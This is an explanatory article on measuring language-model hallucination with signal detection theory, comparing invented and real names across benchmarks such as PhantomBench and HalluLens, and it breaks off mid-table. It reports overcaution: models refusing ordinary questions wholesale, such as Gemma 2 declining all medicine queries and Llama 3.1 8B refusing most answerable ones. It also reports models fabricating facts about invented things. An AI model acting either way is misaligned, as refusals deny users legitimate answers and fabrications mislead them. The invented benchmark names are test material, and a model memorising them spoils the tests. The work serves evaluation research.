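# Signal detection measures of abstention and fabrication in language models

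## Four outcomes when a model is asked about real and invented names

Language models generate text by predicting likely continuations of what a user has typed. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce fluent false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. To measure hallucination, a tester usually has to check each statement against a reliable source, which is slow and often open to dispute. Asking about things that do not exist avoids most of this work, because any fact a model gives about them is wrong by definition.

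Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built a test of more than 60,000 invented terms and names on this principle. One of their examples starts from nuclear chemistry, a real field of study. They replaced its first word with a made-up one and got entermolecule chemistry, which nobody studies. A tester can now ask a model what each of the two means. The model may describe nuclear chemistry or decline to. It may likewise decline to describe entermolecule chemistry, or it may describe it as if it were a real field. Two kinds of name and two kinds of reply make four outcomes:

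| | Model abstains | Model states facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented name** (entermolecule chemistry) | Hit | Miss (a fabrication) |
| **Real name** (nuclear chemistry) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Throughout, the invented name is the signal to detect, and abstaining is the positive response. A model abstains when it declines to give the requested facts, for instance by stating that the thing is unknown or does not seem to exist. The labels come from research on faint signals, and "correct rejection" is an odd term here because the user gets an answer. The term means that the model has correctly rejected the possibility that the name is invented.

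The hit rate is the proportion of invented names on which the model abstains, and the fabrication rate is the remaining proportion of invented names. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of real names on which the model abstains. Each row of the table adds up to 100%, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, one from each row, determine the other two percentages.

Actual replies do not always fit neatly into one cell of the table. Jung and Gonen asked several models for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", an event they had made up. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name, which is a miss. Qwen 3 8B, from Alibaba, replied that no such event appeared to be well documented, which is a hit, but then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 after a train derailment in Atlanta. Mistral 7B first called the crash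 "not a widely known aviation incident", then gave a dated account of a shuttle-train collision at Los Angeles airport. Someone has to decide whether that reply counts as a hit or a miss. Even a clear hit shows only that the model declined to describe the invented thing. When Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies by hand, they found false or made-up claims about related things in 17.2% of them.

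### Why one rate misleads

A test that uses only invented names cannot distinguish a model that abstains on every question from one that abstains only when the name is invented. Both have a hit rate of 100%, but the model that always abstains avoids fabrication only by refusing questions about real names too, which makes it useless. A model that answers every question never refuses one about a real name, but it fabricates an answer about every invented one.

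The same problem arises in memory research. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a participant who studies 25 faces, sees only those 25 again, and says "yes" each time when asked whether the face is familiar. The participant scores 100%. This could be someone with an excellent memory or an amnesic who says "yes" to any face, and the test can't distinguish the two. If the researcher adds 25 new faces, the amnesic who keeps saying "yes" gets all of those wrong and scores 50%. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

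In Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench, the fabrication rate on invented names, averaged over four kinds of question, was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Jung and Gonen also asked the models about common real names. Many models abstained far more on invented names than on real ones. But the three that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on real ones, and Jung and Gonen suggest that part of their good results on invented names may come from a general readiness to abstain.

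A test therefore needs both rates and a sound way to combine them. Simply averaging the proportions of correct replies on the two kinds of name can also mislead. In the table below, models A and B are adapted from two hypothetical participants in Wixted's article, and the other two are the extreme models described above.

| | Abstains on invented names | Abstains on real names | Correct replies, with equal numbers of each |
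|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Model A | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Model B | 98% | 50% | 74% |

Model A has a clearly higher percentage correct than model B. By signal detection measures, the two are equally good at telling invented names from real ones, and they differ only in that model B abstains much more readily.

### Two overlapping hills and a line

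Signal detection theory is a framework for decisions in which a person or machine must sort cases into two kinds, using evidence that can be misleading in any single case.

In signal detection theory, each name in a test has a position on a scale that represents how strong the evidence inside the model is that the name is invented. The real names form a bell-shaped distribution towards the low end, since most of them give only weak evidence of being invented. The invented names form a second distribution higher on the scale. The two overlap because an obscure village festival may leave as little trace in a model's training data as a festival that never took place, and a well-made invented name may closely resemble several real ones.

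The threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is a vertical line somewhere on the scale. The model abstains on every name to the right of the line and answers on every name to the left. The line cuts each hill in two, which gives four outcomes. An invented name is a hit if the model abstains and a fabrication if it answers. A real name is a false alarm if the model abstains and a correct rejection if it answers.

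Two changes can reduce fabrication. If the line moves left, the model abstains on more invented names but also needlessly on more real ones, so hits and false alarms both rise. If the hills move apart, fabrications and false alarms can both fall. The distance between the hills is the model's sensitivity, and the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them is its response bias.

The hills for models A and B are the same distance apart, about two standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely a set of values spreads). Model A's line is exactly halfway between its hills. Model B's line is about one standard deviation to the left of halfway, well into the hill of real names, so it refuses nearly every invented name and half the real ones. To make model B behave like model A, somebody would have to make it less cautious rather than teach it to recognise more invented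 names.

The best position for the line depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often invented names appear. Wixted notes that instructions and incentives influence where people put it.

The distributions of evidence are theoretical. Researchers infer them from the replies by assuming that evidence comes in degrees. Some psychologists dispute this assumption for human memory, and hold that a person either recognises an item or has to guess. Wixted answers that people report graded confidence (sure, fairly sure, doubtful), which fits a continuous scale better. He also argues that using percentage correct does not avoid the issue, because that measure rests on its own, usually unstated, assumptions about how evidence turns into decisions.

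### From radar to psychology

Radar researchers did much of the early mathematical work on signal detection in the 1940s and early 1950s. A radar operator had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft or electrical noise. An operator who reported every mark would never miss a bomber, but would repeatedly send fighters after noise.

Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli), proposed an older version of the same idea in 1860. He suggested that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel slightly different each time someone lifts it. The lighter of two weights can then feel heavier, and the pattern of such errors shows how well a person can tell them apart. Wilson Tanner and John Swets combined the two lines of work in 1954 in a theory of how people detect faint lights. David Green and Swets set out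 the general case in their book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), where they criticised older psychophysical methods for not separating how well people sense something from how willing they are to report it. Medical researchers adopted the analysis in the 1970s and 1980s to judge tests for disease, and it is now routine in machine learning.

### The over-claiming technique

Psychologists asked people about invented things long before anyone tested language models this way. In 1972 Derek Phillips and Kevin Clancy had survey respondents rate their familiarity with invented consumer items and summed the ratings as a measure of exaggeration. Because the survey included no real items, it could not separate a tendency to claim familiarity from a poor ability to tell real items from invented ones.

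Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, fixed this with a questionnaire of 150 items from ten fields, such as history, fine arts and physical sciences. Respondents rate each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Three items in every group of 15 are foils, which do not exist. The page on physical sciences mixes asteroid, photon and plate tectonics with cholarine, ultra-lipid and plates of parallax. The researchers use the ratings to calculate an accuracy score, for how well a person separates real items from foils, and a bias score, for how readily the person claims to know things in general. They decided against using the rate of claimed foils alone, the most obvious measure of over-claiming, because it often rises with the rate of claimed real items and so mixes exaggeration with honest reports of knowledge.

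In their first study, 137 students claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils. Paulhus and colleagues call a claimed real item a hit and a claimed foil a false alarm, which reverses the convention used above for names. Under that earlier convention, the students had a hit rate of 75% (the foils they did not claim) and a false-alarm rate of 56% (the real items they did not claim). The gap between the two rates is 19 percentage points either way, so relabeling does not change how well the students separated real items from foils.

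The two scores measured largely different things. Accuracy predicted results on an intelligence test, with a standardised regression coefficient of 0.52, but had no significant relation to narcissism. Bias predicted narcissism, with a coefficient of 0.35, and predicted intelligence only weakly, with a coefficient of 0.17. Bias fell in a second study when the researchers warned students that some items did not exist, and rose in a third when they asked students to make as good an impression as possible.

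Twenty years later, Speed (2023) gave a set of psychological tests to GPT-3.5, one of the OpenAI models then available through ChatGPT. The tests, reported in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, included the over-claiming questionnaire as a possible measure of hallucination. GPT-3.5 scored perfectly on the questionnaire in both of its first two sessions, on 1 and 2 June 2023. Speed concluded that the questionnaire would not capture hallucination and dropped it.

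That was a reasonable decision about the questionnaire, but it is poor evidence about GPT-3.5. Rating familiarity is much easier than supplying facts. In PhantomBench, six models failed to abstain on 16.2% of invented names when asked whether the thing existed, and on 33.4% when asked what it meant. GPT-3.5 may also have seen some of the items in training, since Paulhus and colleagues printed a sample page and identified its three foils. Speed thought this kind of contamination was a minor concern, partly because many of the tests are hard to find and partly because the model's responses varied from session to session. The second reason does not apply to this test, because the model scored perfectly both times.

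### Recognising non-existence and recognising error

A test with invented names measures whether a model recognises that something does not exist, which is a narrower ability than knowing when its own answer is wrong. If a tester asks when a real festival began and the model gives the wrong year, the outcome is a correct rejection, because the festival exists and the model answered. A model could abstain on every invented name and still get most of its dates wrong.

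Other researchers study the wider ability with similar tools. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) includes an experiment with 1,929 trivia questions, all about real things. For each question, the model judged its own earlier answer and three wrong answers written by another model: one plausible and close to the truth, one on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one from a different subject. The researchers scored the judgements for sensitivity and response bias, as one would with names, but the signal to detect was a wrong answer.

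*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a model's judgement of whether it knows the answer to an ordinary question. Its illusion rate is the proportion of cases in which the model claims knowledge it lacks, and its omission rate is the proportion in which the model denies knowledge it has. If lack of knowledge is the signal, an illusion is a miss and an omission is a false alarm. The paper also reports "Bias", the average of the two error rates, signed to show which is larger. This differs from response bias in signal detection. A model with both error rates at 30% gets a "Bias" of 0.3, but its response bias is zero because its threshold lies at the midpoint.

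## Choosing the invented names and the real names to compare them with

The tester chooses both the invented and the real names, and a different choice can greatly change the sensitivity measured for the same model.

### Making the names

Testers can recombine parts of real names or ask a language model to invent new ones. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) did both in *HalluLens*. For the first method, they took animal, plant and bacteria names from a taxonomic database and medicine names from a list of 250,000 drugs. They then mixed words from different names within each of these four fields to make 2,000 names per field. One result is *Penapis lusitanica*, which they presented to models as an animal. It has the standard form of a species name, a genus followed by an epithet, and the epithet is a real one meaning "Portuguese", as in *Prunus lusitanica*, the Portuguese laurel.

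The second method used language models to invent businesses, events and products. For variety, the prompts specified a type of business and a city, or a type of event and a country. For example, a model invented the name Storyhouse for a bookstore in Hong Kong, and the tested model was then asked for information about it.

One drawback of using a language model to invent names is that it often recognises that they do not exist. When a single model supplied all the names, Mistral Nemo fabricated least often on the names it had invented itself, though still on 74.6% of them. Names from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were harder both for that model and for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bang and colleagues therefore rotated the work among these three models, with two proposing names and the third combining them. When they used Claude 3 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o to help create the names, the ranking of the tested models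 they compared stayed the same.

The two methods produced tests of very different difficulty. Bang and colleagues report a "false acceptance rate", which corresponds to the fabrication rate. Across their 13 models, it averaged 57.9% on the recombined names and 24.3% on the names that models had invented. The table of results clearly shows that all 13 models fabricated more often on the recombined names, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite. Subject matter may explain this gap as well as the method does. The recombined names were all species and medicines, while the others were mostly local businesses and events, and a model may be more likely to abstain when asked about an unfamiliar bookstore.

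Jung and Gonen used only recombination for PhantomBench, with one procedure for technical terms and another for the names of particular things, which they call entities. For technical terms, a program splits two real words, each next to a common prefix or suffix, and joins the start of one to the end of the other. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". The program then replaces half the words of a real term with made-up words or existing words from other terms, which produces terms such as "entermolecule chemistry".

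To invent an entity name, the program finds a word pattern that recurs within a category and attaches a less frequent phrase from the same category. For example, it combines "Methods in", which appears in many conference names, with "Intelligent Human" to make Methods in Intelligent Human. For historical events, it combines "Battle for" with "Wagner" to make Battle for Wagner.

These procedures yielded about 36,900 terms and 25,500 entities in 17 categories. The categories vary widely in size, and 45% of all the names come from a single set of medical terms. An average over all the names would therefore reflect medical vocabulary more than anything else. Jung and Gonen's overall rates avoid this by weighting each category equally.

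Both teams designed their methods to produce new names on demand. This is useful because a published list of invented names can end up in the training data of later models, and the names are then no longer unfamiliar to those models.

### Checking that the names do not exist

Recombination sometimes produces the name of a real thing. To catch these cases, Jung and Gonen searched Dolma for each name. Dolma is a public collection of web pages, academic papers, books, code and encyclopedia articles, with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They discarded every name that appeared even once, in any of four capitalisation styles.

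Some real things will pass this check. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that a thing can exist without appearing in the corpus, and that the text in Dolma ends in 2023. An exact-match search will also miss things that people usually spell differently or know mainly by a name in another language.

Invented phrases whose meaning is clear from their parts, such as "levamisole dermatitis", are more troublesome. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, and dermatitis is skin inflammation. A model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has interpreted it sensibly, but the test would probably count the reply as a fabrication.

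Bang and colleagues checked their recombined names against the databases that had supplied the parts, and searched the web for the names that models had invented. The database check is weaker. They say the taxonomic database holds over 145,000 records, but biologists have described well over a million species, so a recombined name missing from the database could still belong to a real species.

Any real names left among the invented ones lower the highest score a model can get. If three in every hundred are real and a model correctly describes all three, its hit rate cannot exceed 97%. The most knowledgeable models lose the most, because they are the most likely to recognise obscure real names that the tester missed.

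A model with web access can check a name much as the tester does. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped commercial models abstain on invented names, probably because it returned nothing. They add that in languages other than English, a search may also return little about real things and so lead to needless abstention. A tester has to decide whether to test the model alone or with search, and use the same setting for both lists.

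### Names that look invented

An invented name can look invented even if searches find no real match for it. If the invented names differ from the real ones in style, a model can tell the two lists apart without knowing what exists, and its measured sensitivity will be too high.

Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate a sample of names from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether the name seems realistic and well formed) and specificity (whether it points to something definite, unlike "purple vegetable"). They compared the invented names with rare real ones.

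| | Invented | Rare real | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms: plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 |
| Terms: specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 |
| Entities: plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| Entities: specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The invented entities were about one point vaguer than the real ones on the five-point scale. Some of the published examples have other faults. "Hama Battle of Fort" has its words in an odd order, and "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" puts an event in a competition for a different sport. A model could reject either name without using stored information about the event.

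The other three comparisons offer little reassurance, because the comparison group held only 10 rare real terms and 12 rare real entities, too few to detect a moderate difference reliably. The two raters also hardly agreed on how plausible the terms were. Their agreement score was 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

One practical check is to mix the two lists and ask people who do not know the subject to guess which names are invented. If they do clearly better than chance, the names contain cues that a model could also use.

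### Choosing the real names

The real names determine the false-alarm rate, so they need as much care as the invented ones. In HalluLens, Google's two Gemma 2 models refused to give information about any medicine, real or invented, and so received a fabrication rate of zero on invented medicines. If a tester compared those invented medicines with real animals, which the models are willing to describe, the models would seem almost perfect at telling invented names from real ones. If the tester used real medicines instead, the models would abstain on those too, and the tester would see that they were reacting to the subject.

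The invented and real names should cover the same types of thing in the same proportions. Jung and Gonen drew their real names from the same sources as their invented ones, but could not always find enough. They had 100 invented elections but only 23 common real ones, and 60 invented legal terms but no rare real ones. If a model abstains unusually often when asked about elections, this imbalance will raise its hit rate more than its false-alarm rate.

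To balance the types of names, the tester matches each invented name with a real name of the same type. Using equal numbers of invented and real names helps, but does not guarantee this balance. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used 24 real entities and 24 that do not exist to check whether a training method had damaged a model's ability to tell what is real. They adapted the test from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. The test gives the model an unfinished text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and measures how likely the model is to continue with "real".

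Nutter and colleagues give examples of real and made-up entities that could be paired by type. The real ones include penicillin and the AI company Anthropic. The made-up ones include tavoxidine, which sounds like a drug, and Orrenhaus Labs, which sounds like a company. But penicillin is among the best-known drugs in the world, so it and tavoxidine would differ greatly in familiarity. An obscure real drug would be a more demanding comparison for tavoxidine.

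Both papers also test names from well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts and the Millennium Falcon. These belong on neither list in a test of fabrication, because a model can answer questions about Hogwarts by repeating what the novels say, without making anything up. Results for famous fictional names can also differ from results for invented ones. In the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, the average probability of "real" was 86.5 percentage points higher for real entities than for famous fictional ones, and 78.0 points higher than for invented ones.

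### Existence and knowledge

The tester must also decide how well known the real names should be. Suppose a user asks about a real village festival that never appeared in a model's training data. The honest reply is that the model does not know of it, but this counts as a false alarm because the festival exists. A made-up founding date counts as a correct rejection, as does any other wrong answer about a real thing.

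One could score by knowledge instead, so that the signal to detect is a name the model does not know. For invented names this changes nothing, because no model knows them. For real names it reverses the two outcomes that involve an unknown name:

| Real name and reply | Scored by existence | Scored by knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the name and abstains | False alarm | False alarm |
| Model knows the name and states facts | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
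| Model does not know the name and abstains | False alarm | Hit |
| Model does not know the name and states facts | Correct rejection | Miss |

Scoring by knowledge is closer to what users want, but it is much harder because the tester has to infer what each model knows. The tester needs to establish only once, for all models, whether a thing exists.

Bang and colleagues ran into this difficulty in another part of HalluLens, where they wanted questions that models ought to be able to answer. They drew the questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models had trained on it, and counted every refusal as false. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the questions. It got 48.4% of the rest wrong, so it would probably have gotten many of the refused questions wrong too. A small model may have processed a page in training and retained little of it.

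The tester can check exposure for one model, OLMo-7B, which was trained on the same version of Dolma that Jung and Gonen searched. They included this open model for that reason. A count of zero means that the exact name was absent from OLMo-7B's training text. For other models, the count is only a rough guide to how often the name appeared.

Very common names avoid most of the problem, because almost any model will have learned them, so the two ways of scoring nearly agree. But they make the test easy, because a model can do well by abstaining on everything unfamiliar. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats obscure things that exist.

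### Evidence from rare and niche names

Jung and Gonen compared invented names with both common and rare real ones. The common names appeared at least 500 times in Dolma, and the rare ones at most 15 times. They calculated abstention rates for eight models, four kinds of question and two groups of names (terms and entities), which gave 64 combinations. Across these combinations, the abstention rate on invented names correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare names, but only at 0.322 with the rate on common names. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones when researchers study how models handle unfamiliar subjects.

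The same result is a concern for a test of sensitivity, because it suggests that models may find rare real names hard to tell from invented ones. But a correlation shows only that the two abstention rates rise and fall together, not that they are close. If a model abstained on 80% of invented names and 40% of rare ones in one setting, and on 60% and 20% in another, the correlation would be perfect even though the rates were 40 points apart in both. Part of the correlation may also come from response bias, since a model that abstains readily will abstain on both kinds of unfamiliar name.

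Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, did find a gap between niche real items and invented ones. In a side experiment to their main benchmark, they asked short questions about artworks and research papers, half of them real and half invented. The real items were works by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Each of the four groups had 50 questions, and the niche and invented items used the same question templates. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, by an artist who does not exist.

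Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the niche ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented items have no consistent trace in the training data, while niche items often have a faint one, which makes the model more likely to guess because a guess has some chance of being right. Bang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they placed invented businesses and events in real cities and countries. Fabrication was highest for places mentioned moderately often in books, and lower for obscure and famous places.

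The models did well on the niche items when scored by whether the artwork existed, since they abstained on invented artworks and answered questions about real ones. But many of those answers count as failures when scored by whether the models knew the answer, because they guessed the dimensions or the gallery.

The gap that Fan and colleagues found is compatible with Jung and Gonen's correlation. The two teams also tested different material and different models. A paper with 40 citations may appear in many more documents than a term with 15 matches in Dolma, and Fan and colleagues included far more capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues' history questions would not help settle the matter, because the team describes the details in them as "extremely obscure or fabricated", which leaves it unclear whether a given detail is real or invented.

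A tester who wants to cover both easy and difficult cases can include common and rare real names, but should report a separate false-alarm rate for each. A pooled rate would depend on how many of each the list contained.

### Wording the questions

The same invented names can produce very different fabrication rates depending on the question. Jung and Gonen put four basic kinds of question to six models. Averaged over the models and the categories of name, the rates were:

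| Question about the invented name | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16.2% |
| When did it happen or begin? | 22.0% |
| Where did it happen or begin? | 28.7% |
| What does it mean or refer to? | 33.4% |

Asking whether a thing exists raises the possibility that it doesn't, while the other questions presuppose that it does. Jung and Gonen also suggest that a question about meaning has a wider range of plausible answers than one about a date or place. In a further test on terms, questions about origin, uses and related concepts caused more fabrication than questions about dates and places.

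These differences have no standard correction because not all models respond to wording in the same way. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fabricated on 4.1% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and on 54.8% when asked what they meant. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, fabricated more often when asked whether something existed (10.0%) than when asked for a date (1.4%).

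The questions about the invented names and the real names need the same wording. If a tester asked whether the invented names exist but asked what the real names mean, the average hit rate in Jung and Gonen's results would be 83.8%, instead of the 66.6% from asking about meaning. The tester would credit the models with 17 percentage points that came from the wording.

Questions about real and invented names should match in everything but the name. Bang and colleagues used ten wordings, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?", which identifies the brand as a printer maker. A question about a real brand should include the same kind of description, and each of the ten wordings should appear equally often with real and invented names.

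The question's wording must also suit the real names. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions by type and found that, for common names, a larger share treated the thing as real but declined to give the detail. That can be a reasonable reply to "Where was nuclear chemistry discovered?", since a field of study may have no single place of discovery. If such replies count as false alarms, the false-alarm rate will include cases in which the model treated the thing as real. A question that has a definite answer for every real name avoids this.

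### Removing names that confuse the model

If a tester removes the names that the model got wrong in a trial run, on the grounds that they are ambiguous or unfair, sensitivity will look higher than it is. This is because the removed names come from the part of the scale where the distributions for real and invented names overlap.

Take a list of 100 invented and 100 real names. The model abstains on 70 of the invented names and 20 of the real ones, so it has made 30 fabrications and 20 false alarms. The tester removes half of each kind of error:

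| | Full list | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names on which the model abstains | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 85 (82%) |
| Real names on which the model abstains | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Distance between the hills, in standard deviations | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The measured distance grows by more than half, although the model has not changed. Removing every name the model got wrong would give a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%. Keeping only the invented names that had fooled a model in an earlier test would make the measured distance too small.

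Selecting names this way can be reasonable in a study with a different aim, such as finding out whether further training damages a model's ability to tell real names from invented ones. Starting with names that the model already classifies correctly makes any damage easy to see. But the starting score then reflects the selection and doesn't measure the model's sensitivity on names in general. The selection can also exaggerate the damage, because some names will have passed the first test by luck, and the model will get a few of them wrong the second time even if the training did no harm. Testing a copy of the model twice on the same names, without the further training, shows how much the score falls for this reason alone.

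Testers can still remove faulty names if they choose which ones without looking at the tested model's replies. Jung and Gonen's corpus search and Bang and colleagues' web search both meet this condition. When a model's reply reveals that a supposedly invented thing exists, the tester should recheck every name on the list by the same method, including those the model abstained on.

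## Deciding which replies count as abstentions

Once the names and questions are ready, the tester collects the replies and labels each one as an abstention or an answer. Many replies have features of both, and the rule for labelling them can change the fabrication rate considerably.

### Kinds of reply

Suppose a tester invents the Tewksbourne Mop Fair and asks a model when it began. Mop fairs are real events where English farm workers used to find employers, and Tewkesbury still has one each October. Jung and Gonen sort replies into six categories, A to F, which the table below illustrates with invented replies. The last column gives a suggested label for a yes-or-no count.

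| Category | Example reply | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|
| A: Uncertainty | "I don't know", or "There does not seem to be a fair of that name" | Yes |
| B: Alternative | "Do you mean the Tewkesbury Mop Fair, which takes place each October?" | Yes |
| C: Context | "Where did you read about it? I need more detail" | Yes |
| D: Guess from the parts | "I don't know this one, but mop fairs were hiring fairs, so it was probably one of those" | Yes, if the model presents it as a guess |
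| E: Presumed existence | "The fair grew up gradually and has no exact founding date" | No |
| F: Answer | "The fair began in 1742" | No |

Jung and Gonen count categories A to E as abstentions, but the table excludes E. In the example for E, the model abstains by declining to give a date but fabricates an account of how the fair grew. A yes-or-no count allows only one label per reply. "No" is the better choice here because the test measures whether a model identifies a thing as nonexistent, and this reply describes the fair as real.

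Jung and Gonen's instructions conflict on this point. They used one prompt to sort replies into the six categories and another for the yes-or-no count behind their fabrication rates. In the second, they told the grader to reject replies that give information about the term "as if it exists" without enough caveats, which could exclude some replies in category E.

The same rule has to apply to real names. Suppose a model gives type E replies for 4 of 100 invented names and 12 of 100 real ones. Counting these replies as abstentions adds 4 percentage points to the hit rate and 12 to the false-alarm rate. The model then looks worse at telling invented names from real ones, partly because of correct replies that some real things have no founding date.

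Categories B and D need limits. A spelling correction counts as an abstention only if the user can see it. If the model gives the date of the Tewkesbury fair without mentioning the change of name, the user will take it for the date of the Tewksbourne fair. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) similarly counts a reply to a question with a false premise as an abstention if it points out the mistake, even if the model then answers a corrected question. A guess from the parts of a name counts if the model says it is guessing and adds nothing beyond what the words suggest. This is hardest to judge when the question is about meaning, because the guess then answers the question.

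A reply that contains both a disclaimer and details about the invented thing counts as a fabrication, as with Mistral 7B's reply about the invented Delta Air train crash. Qwen 3 8B's reply counts as an abstention because its story about a grounded plane was not about the crash.

By this rule, "It began in 1742, I think" is also a fabrication, though other teams might label it differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets, defines abstention broadly enough to include replies with caveats and replies that answer only part of the question. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks, includes cases where the model blocks a problematic step but completes the safe ones. Both definitions suit requests that a model can partly fulfil, but a question about when an invented fair began has no part that a model could answer correctly.

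Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first and can hit the length limit before they answer. An unfinished reply is neither an abstention nor a fabrication. Jung and Gonen asked GPT-OSS 20B, at its medium reasoning setting, for the place associated with invented terms, and it completed only 24.5% of its replies. They excluded the unfinished ones, so the fabrication rate of 43.9% on those questions describes about a quarter of the terms. The tester should report the number of unfinished replies, since the model may hit the limit most often on the terms that are hardest for it.

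### Checking the grader

In a large test, the grader is usually another language model. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared its abstention labels with those of four graduate students, one of them an author, on 120 replies.

Jung and Gonen compared the labels using a method from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). For each person, the researcher finds the share of replies on which the grader agrees with the other people at least as well as that person does, and the share on which that person agrees with them at least as well as the grader does. The grader wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of using a language model, which Jung and Gonen set at 15 percentage points. To pass, a grader has to win against at least half the people.

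Gemini won against all four annotators. On average, it agreed with the other annotators at least as well as the omitted one did on 98% of replies. This is good evidence that Gemini can replace one of the four, but it does not mean that 98% of its labels were right. A reply on which everyone agrees counts in favour of both the grader and the omitted annotator. The allowance also lets a grader pass when it is slightly worse than a person.

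A signal detection analysis needs separate rates for how often the grader misses an abstention and how often it mistakes an answer for one. A single agreement figure combines these errors. Kirichenko and colleagues report 88% accuracy against human labels for their grader, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports 96.3% for another grader.

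Two papers do give the direction of the errors. In one check for *AgentAbstain*, the grader disagreed with the majority of three people on 4 of 200 replies, and each time it counted an abstention where they did not. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a grader disagreed with one person on 16 of 100 replies, and in 10 of those only the grader counted an abstention. These numbers are too small to show that graders generally overcount abstentions. Overcounting would raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, making a model look more cautious than it is. Errors in both directions would bring the two rates closer together and lower the measured sensitivity.

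*Over-Searching* considers the overcounting acceptable, arguing that it does not systematically favour any model. But all 100 replies in the check came from GPT-4o-mini, so it could not show whether overcounting differs between models. A grader that mistakes caveats for abstentions would overcount most for models that add the most caveats.

In a test with one list of real names and one of invented names, a grader that knows which list a name comes from may judge the same words differently. It might treat "I can find little about it" as a denial for an invented name but as a passing remark for a real one. Jung and Gonen's prompt describes the question to the grader as being about "a non-existing term". The tester should instead use the same grading prompt for both lists, without indicating whether the named thing exists. People should then check a random sample of replies from each list without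 seeing the grader's labels.

### False claims inside abstentions

A reply correctly labelled as an abstention can still contain false claims. Of the 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen read by hand, 23 contained specific factual claims about related things. They checked these claims on the web and found false or made-up ones in 11 of the 64 replies, the 17.2% reported earlier. Because the sample is small, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. The sample also mixed several models and prompts, so this is not a rate for any one model.

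These 11 replies should still count as abstentions, because the model did not treat the invented name as real. But a user who reads a false story about a related event is misinformed, so the tester can separately report the proportion of abstentions that contain a false claim. This requires fact-checking, which using invented names otherwise makes unnecessary, so it is practical only for a sample of replies.

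### The cut-off and the rating scale

Replies range from flat denial to confident detail, and a yes-or-no count divides that range at one point. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, show how much the choice of point matters. They tested 57 models on 200 invented bacterial names, in four sets of 50:

- two English words (Blue Apple)
- two Latin words (*Corpus magnum*)
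- a real genus with an invented species name (*Escherichia phantasmus*)
- an invented genus with a real species name (*Pseudobacterium coli*)

Münch and colleagues asked each model to rate its own knowledge of the bacterium as limited, intermediate or extensive, rather than grading free text. Two of their three question templates also allowed "NA", for no knowledge. If only intermediate and extensive ratings count as fabrications, fabrication rates range from 0–0.5% for the best models to about 65% for the worst. If limited ratings count too, they range from about 0.5% to 92%.

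Neither cut-off is clearly right. A rating of "limited" knowledge for *Escherichia phantasmus* may only reflect knowledge of *Escherichia*, a real and very well-known genus. In the template without "NA", "limited" was also the closest a model could come to abstaining without refusing to choose a label.

Münch and colleagues also average the labels over all the questions to get a score, with 3 points for "NA" or a refusal, 2 for "limited", 1 for "intermediate" and 0 for "extensive". This treats the steps between labels as equal, and it can give the same score to very different models. A model that always answers "limited" scores 2, as does one that answers "NA" for two-thirds of the names and "extensive" for the rest.

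Signal detection theory makes better use of graded replies, provided that the tester also has them for real names. Suppose a model rates its knowledge of 100 invented and 100 real bacteria:

| | NA | Limited | Intermediate | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
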